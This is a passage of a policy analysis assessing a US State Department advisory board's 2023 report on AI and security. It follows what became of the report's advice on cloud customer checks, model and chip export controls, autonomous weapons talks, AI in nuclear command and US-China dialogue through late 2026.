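
The board preferred a tiered know-your-customer rule to a ban on such rentals. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and check riskier ones more strictly. A student who rented one chip for an afternoon might have to give only a name and a payment card, while a company that wanted thousands of chips for months might have to show who owned it. The rule would leave most ordinary business unaffected while letting the government know who was training large models. A ban would require many of the same checks, since a cloud company must identify its Chinese customers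 before it can refuse them.

Under the rule, cloud companies would have to pay for the checks and honest customers would lose some privacy. Some of those customers might move to foreign providers that asked fewer questions. Evasion would also be fairly easy for small jobs. If the strict checks began at 1,000 chips, to use another invented number, a buyer could set up ten companies that each rented 200. The rule would work better against training large models than against everyday use, because training needs fast connections between chips and is therefore much harder to split up. Running a finished model is easy to split up, since each chip or small group of chips can serve different users.

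On page 36 the board went further and urged licences for exports of the riskiest AI models, though it left this out of its formal recommendations. A licence can work for a model that a company keeps on its own computers, but once someone has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them. An American licence also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a similar model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary ones. The leading American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Licensing exports of the best American models would therefore now delay foreign access to similar general abilities by about three months. The delay could be longer for a specialised model, such as one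 for designing proteins, if nobody abroad had built an equivalent.

### Had the chip controls set China back "years"?

The board forecast on page 33 that the chip controls would set China back "years". This looks wrong, judging by the models that Chinese companies have released. Raschka's figure of 93 days measures how long downloadable models took to match benchmark scores that proprietary models had already reached. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models at 53. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

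These figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. They also leave out the stronger models that American companies have built but not released.

The gap looks very different when measured by computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the Chinese site's capacity doubled every year, it would take almost four years to reach the American site's present capacity. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that "years" may be about right for hardware.

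Both results can be true because training one good model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of people or running many experiments at once. Chinese companies have also become good at using each chip efficiently, and some could rent advanced chips abroad through the gap the board had identified. A hardware shortage may therefore limit how widely China can use AI, including in its armed forces, more than it lowers the test scores of its best model.

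Neither measure fully tests the forecast, because a country has been "set back" if it is behind where it would otherwise have been. Without the controls, Chinese companies might by now have caught up with American ones or passed them. But a reader in 2023 would probably have taken the board to mean that Chinese AI would be years behind, and the Chinese models themselves are not.

### Minerals and staff

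The advice on supply chains also covered critical minerals, some of which are used in chips and other electronics. China refines most of the world's gallium, and in August 2023, while the board was still at work, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. The United States therefore had to expect that its chip controls could lead China to restrict the materials used to make chips.

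The State Department would need people who understood the technology to carry out any of this advice. The board advised it to hire more technical staff and offer bonuses to attract and keep them. It also proposed liaisons with the national laboratories and a diplomatic reserve of outside experts to call on when needed. The liaisons are probably the cheapest proposal, since the laboratories already employ people who know both AI and nuclear weapons. Bonuses could narrow the pay gap with AI companies but would hardly close it, and money is not the only obstacle. At the laboratories' 2021 workshop, Hague cited a national commission on AI, which had found that delays in granting security clearances were the main deterrent for technology experts. A reserve could help with that if its members obtained clearances in advance and kept them while working elsewhere, but the department would then have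 to manage conflicts of interest among advisers whose employers sell AI.

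## Reception and what became of the advice, November 2023 to December 2026

The report drew little public attention. Nextgov published the fullest account, which concentrated on biological and chemical weapons and quoted the board's finding that there was "no consensus" in the US government on how to approach the combined risks of biotechnology and AI. The article did not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command, the subjects on which the board's advice was easiest to dispute. ExecutiveGov printed a short summary of the Department's announcement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, later listed the report in an online guide to US agencies without discussing its contents.

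There is no known public reply to the report from Blinken or Jenkins, and no known congressional hearing on it or detailed scholarly assessment of it. Officials may still have read it, since the board delivered it to the one who had asked for it, and officials often use advice without citing it.

### Measures already under way

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day before the board voted and 17 days before the Department released the report. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It also gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Both measures overlapped with the board's advice. In January 2021, President Donald Trump had already ordered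 a rule on checking cloud customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names.

The Political Declaration was also well advanced. More than 40 countries had endorsed it before the report came out.

Much of the advice therefore supported work that the government had already begun. Such support can still help an official defend a policy against another department, for instance, but the overlap makes it hard to attribute what followed to the report. Commerce published its proposed cloud rule on 29 January 2024, the day after the executive order's 90-day deadline, so the order is enough to explain the timing. The government may even have influenced the report, since the study group had spent a year consulting officials of the administration that was writing the order.

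Adopting a proposal distinctive to the board, such as its diplomatic reserve of outside experts, would be better evidence of influence. There is no public sign that the Department created such a reserve.

| Advice | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the Political Declaration | 58 countries had joined by late 2024, after the nuclear clause was gone | Non-binding; no later endorsements on record |
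| Keep "human judgment" as the standard and work through the Geneva talks | Draft text came to combine "control and judgment" | Mandate ends in 2026; no treaty in force |
| Limit AI in nuclear command (body of the report only) | US-China statement in November 2024 | No binding international commitment |
| Talk to China, starting with unofficial experts | Official AI talks in May 2024; new dialogue agreed in September 2026 | Few details public |
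| Make cloud companies identify customers | Rule proposed in January 2024 | No final rule on record; chip licensing rule since 19 November 2026 |
| License exports of the riskiest models (body of the report only) | Controls issued in January 2025 and dropped in May 2025 | Export controls used case by case |
| Promote gene synthesis security among allies | US screening framework in April 2024 | Replacement ordered in May 2025 |
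| Hire more technical staff | Reorganisation and layoffs in 2025 | Effect on expertise unmeasured |

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, called on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In early November 2023, within days of the board's vote, the State Department published a revised version without that clause. The department probably dropped it because most of the countries it hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, so the clause would not have affected them, while nuclear-armed states might have hesitated over it. The board had recommended the Declaration but had also wanted limits on AI in nuclear command.

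A similar clause appeared in the "Blueprint for Action", another non-binding text, at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that 63 countries endorsed the Blueprint. The United States was one of them. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries backed the closing declaration of the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that the United States and China did not. The board had preferred voluntary commitments partly because the United States could lead them, and the US decision not to back the declaration was a sign that the country had become less willing to lead.

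In Geneva, governments partly narrowed their dispute over "control" and "judgment". Since 2024 they have worked from a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, regularly revises. In 2025 most of them accepted his phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The phrase includes "control", the word the board wanted to avoid, but it also allows the amount of control to vary with the weapon and the setting, which is close to the Pentagon's view. The United States argued that control and judgment were useful guidance on how to obey the law of armed conflict but not legal requirements in themselves. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the law already implied them.

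The board's worry about precision-guided weapons came up again in the argument over definitions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding "identify" could exclude too many weapons. Governments agreed more about weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. Palayer and Bruun report that in 2024 nearly every government except Russia and a few others thought such weapons should count as prohibited.

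UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, the year the group's mandate ends. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, though they did not say whether the result should be binding. Others replied that existing law was enough. Bruun and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the group could settle the elements of an agreement in its last year. If it failed, the countries that wanted a treaty could move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as countries did to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

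The board had considered such a move. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it urged the Department to prepare a diplomatic strategy "to guide the launch" of a separate treaty-writing process. Because the board preferred existing efforts, it more likely wanted the Department to be ready if other countries started such a process than to support a new treaty itself. The advice was more useful at the end of 2026 than when the board gave it.

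### Nuclear weapons and talks with China

The board's advice to start with unofficial US-China talks was partly out of date when it appeared. American and Chinese experts had been meeting unofficially about military AI since 2019, and officials of the two governments met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China soon discontinued the nuclear arms control talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The two governments held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

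On 16 November 2024, exactly a year after the report's release, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the closest any event came to what the board had advised on nuclear command. The statement was short, had no means of verification, and covered only the decision itself, not the analysis behind it.

Congress adopted a related policy a month later in the annual defence act. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act contains no detailed ban, but a new president cannot cancel it with a signature alone. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order that way on his first day back in office in January 2025.

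The United States and China resumed official contact on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November. An incident channel would give a government a quick way to explain an unintended attack, though an opponent might not believe the explanation.

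Expectations then rose for a summit of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that negotiators were working on limits on AI in nuclear command. The presidents' joint declaration, published in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Arms Control Association noted that they set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. However, Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts.

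The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more hopeful account. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

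Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons. Read literally, it could forbid a ship's defensive gun from choosing its own targets, which the Pentagon's directive permits. But if "involved" includes the officer who switched the gun on, it forbids very little. It is therefore hard to count the understanding as progress until one of the governments publishes its terms. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is similarly cautious. It argues that governments have found it fairly easy to disown the idea of AI launching a nuclear weapon but have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

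The same paper gives two reasons to keep trying. The first is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could still matter by the time they have fully adopted today's AI. The second is that companies develop much of the technology in the open. Governments can refer to public testing standards in an agreement more easily than to secret military ones. The first argument is weaker where a military can update software it already uses, because a better model may reach officers in weeks.

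### Cloud customers, chips and models

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule close to the board's tiered approach. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, with procedures suited to each company's size and risks. There is no record of a final version, so for three years after the report Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, as the board had warned.

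The government has since chosen a different instrument, a Commerce Department rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is closer than customer checks to the restriction on rentals that the board had advised against, although it requires licences rather than banning rentals outright. The two approaches overlap, because a data centre operator must know who its customers are to tell whether it needs a licence. The new rule also controls the chips, which are easier to count than hours of computing.

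The Biden administration issued a rule in its last week, in January 2025, requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, defined by the computing power used to train them. The requirement resembled the board's suggestion of licences for the riskiest models. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

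A year later, the Trump administration used export controls on AI models anyway. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

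The board had foreseen that the government would want this power, but its proposal was closer to the 2025 rule than to what happened in 2026. A published threshold lets a company work out before a launch whether it needs a licence. Officials who decide case by case can respond to a danger that no threshold covers, but companies and foreign customers have to guess what they will decide. Foreign customers who fear suddenly losing access have a reason to choose a Chinese model they can download and keep.

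The White House published a framework for gene synthesis screening in April 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

### The reorganised department

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation in April 2025 that took effect in July. It merged the bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability with the bureau for international security and nonproliferation. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with hostile uses of AI as well as cyberspace, outer space and undersea cables. The Under Secretary gained the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement, and now oversees five bureaus instead of three.

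In March 2026, DiNanno, the Under Secretary appointed by Trump, defended the changes in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. He said that the two merged bureaus had often been at odds, and that the Department had previously failed to anticipate how adversaries could turn new technology into weapons. The second claim is too strong, because Jenkins had asked the board about this in 2022 and the Biden administration had created a special envoy to coordinate policy on AI and other emerging technologies.

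Two former officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), offered a more independent defence in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. They argued that having one assistant secretary instead of two would not damage arms control, because the main obstacle was that Russia and China did not want to negotiate seriously. Both old bureaus had handled parts of biological weapons policy, which was hard to explain to foreign governments. An Under Secretary who controlled more aid would also have more influence inside the Department and over other countries. But Schwartz and Wier worried about staff cuts, and thought money and people would matter more than the merger.

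Kimball (2025), by contrast, reported in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that current and former officials expected the merger to leave fewer senior people with less time for arms control. They also feared that cuts and retirements would cause a loss of specialised knowledge. Administrations had already reorganised these offices four times since the late 1990s, including a 2005 merger that the Obama administration partly reversed in 2010. Repeated reorganisations can drive out experts even when each plan seems sensible.

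The Department laid off more than 1,300 employees in the United States in July 2025. No public count shows how many of them understood AI or weapons inspection, so the critics' prediction about expertise remains plausible but unconfirmed. DiNanno described the new bureau's responsibilities but not the size or training of its staff. He put the combined annual budget under his control at $9.1 billion, but most of that is foreign aid, including support for police and anti-drug work, so the figure is little guide to technical skill. The new bureau meets the board's request for people who understand the technology only if it employs them.

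The administration shares the board's hope that AI can help with verification. DiNanno said his staff were working on Trump's idea of an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1970s treaty that bans such weapons, and hoped to have it "in the very near term". The treaty has no inspection system, so even a modest tool could help. False alarms would be a severe problem, though, because a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons.

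### The board after 2024

The board was still active a year after the AI report, and the State Department released three more of the board's studies on 20 November 2024. The Department had renewed the board's two-year charter in June 2023, and by then it was close to expiring. The Department had announced a renewal every two years since at least July 2019, when it published *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board* (2019).

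No notice of a renewal in 2025 has been found, nor any announcement that the Department abolished the board, nor any sign of a later meeting. Federal rules require agencies to publish a notice when they renew such a panel, so the lack of one suggests that the charter lapsed around the middle of 2025, at about the time of the reorganisation, although a notice may have been missed. If the charter did lapse, the board lost its authority to meet, and its members have since had no official role in asking the Department what it did with the advice.
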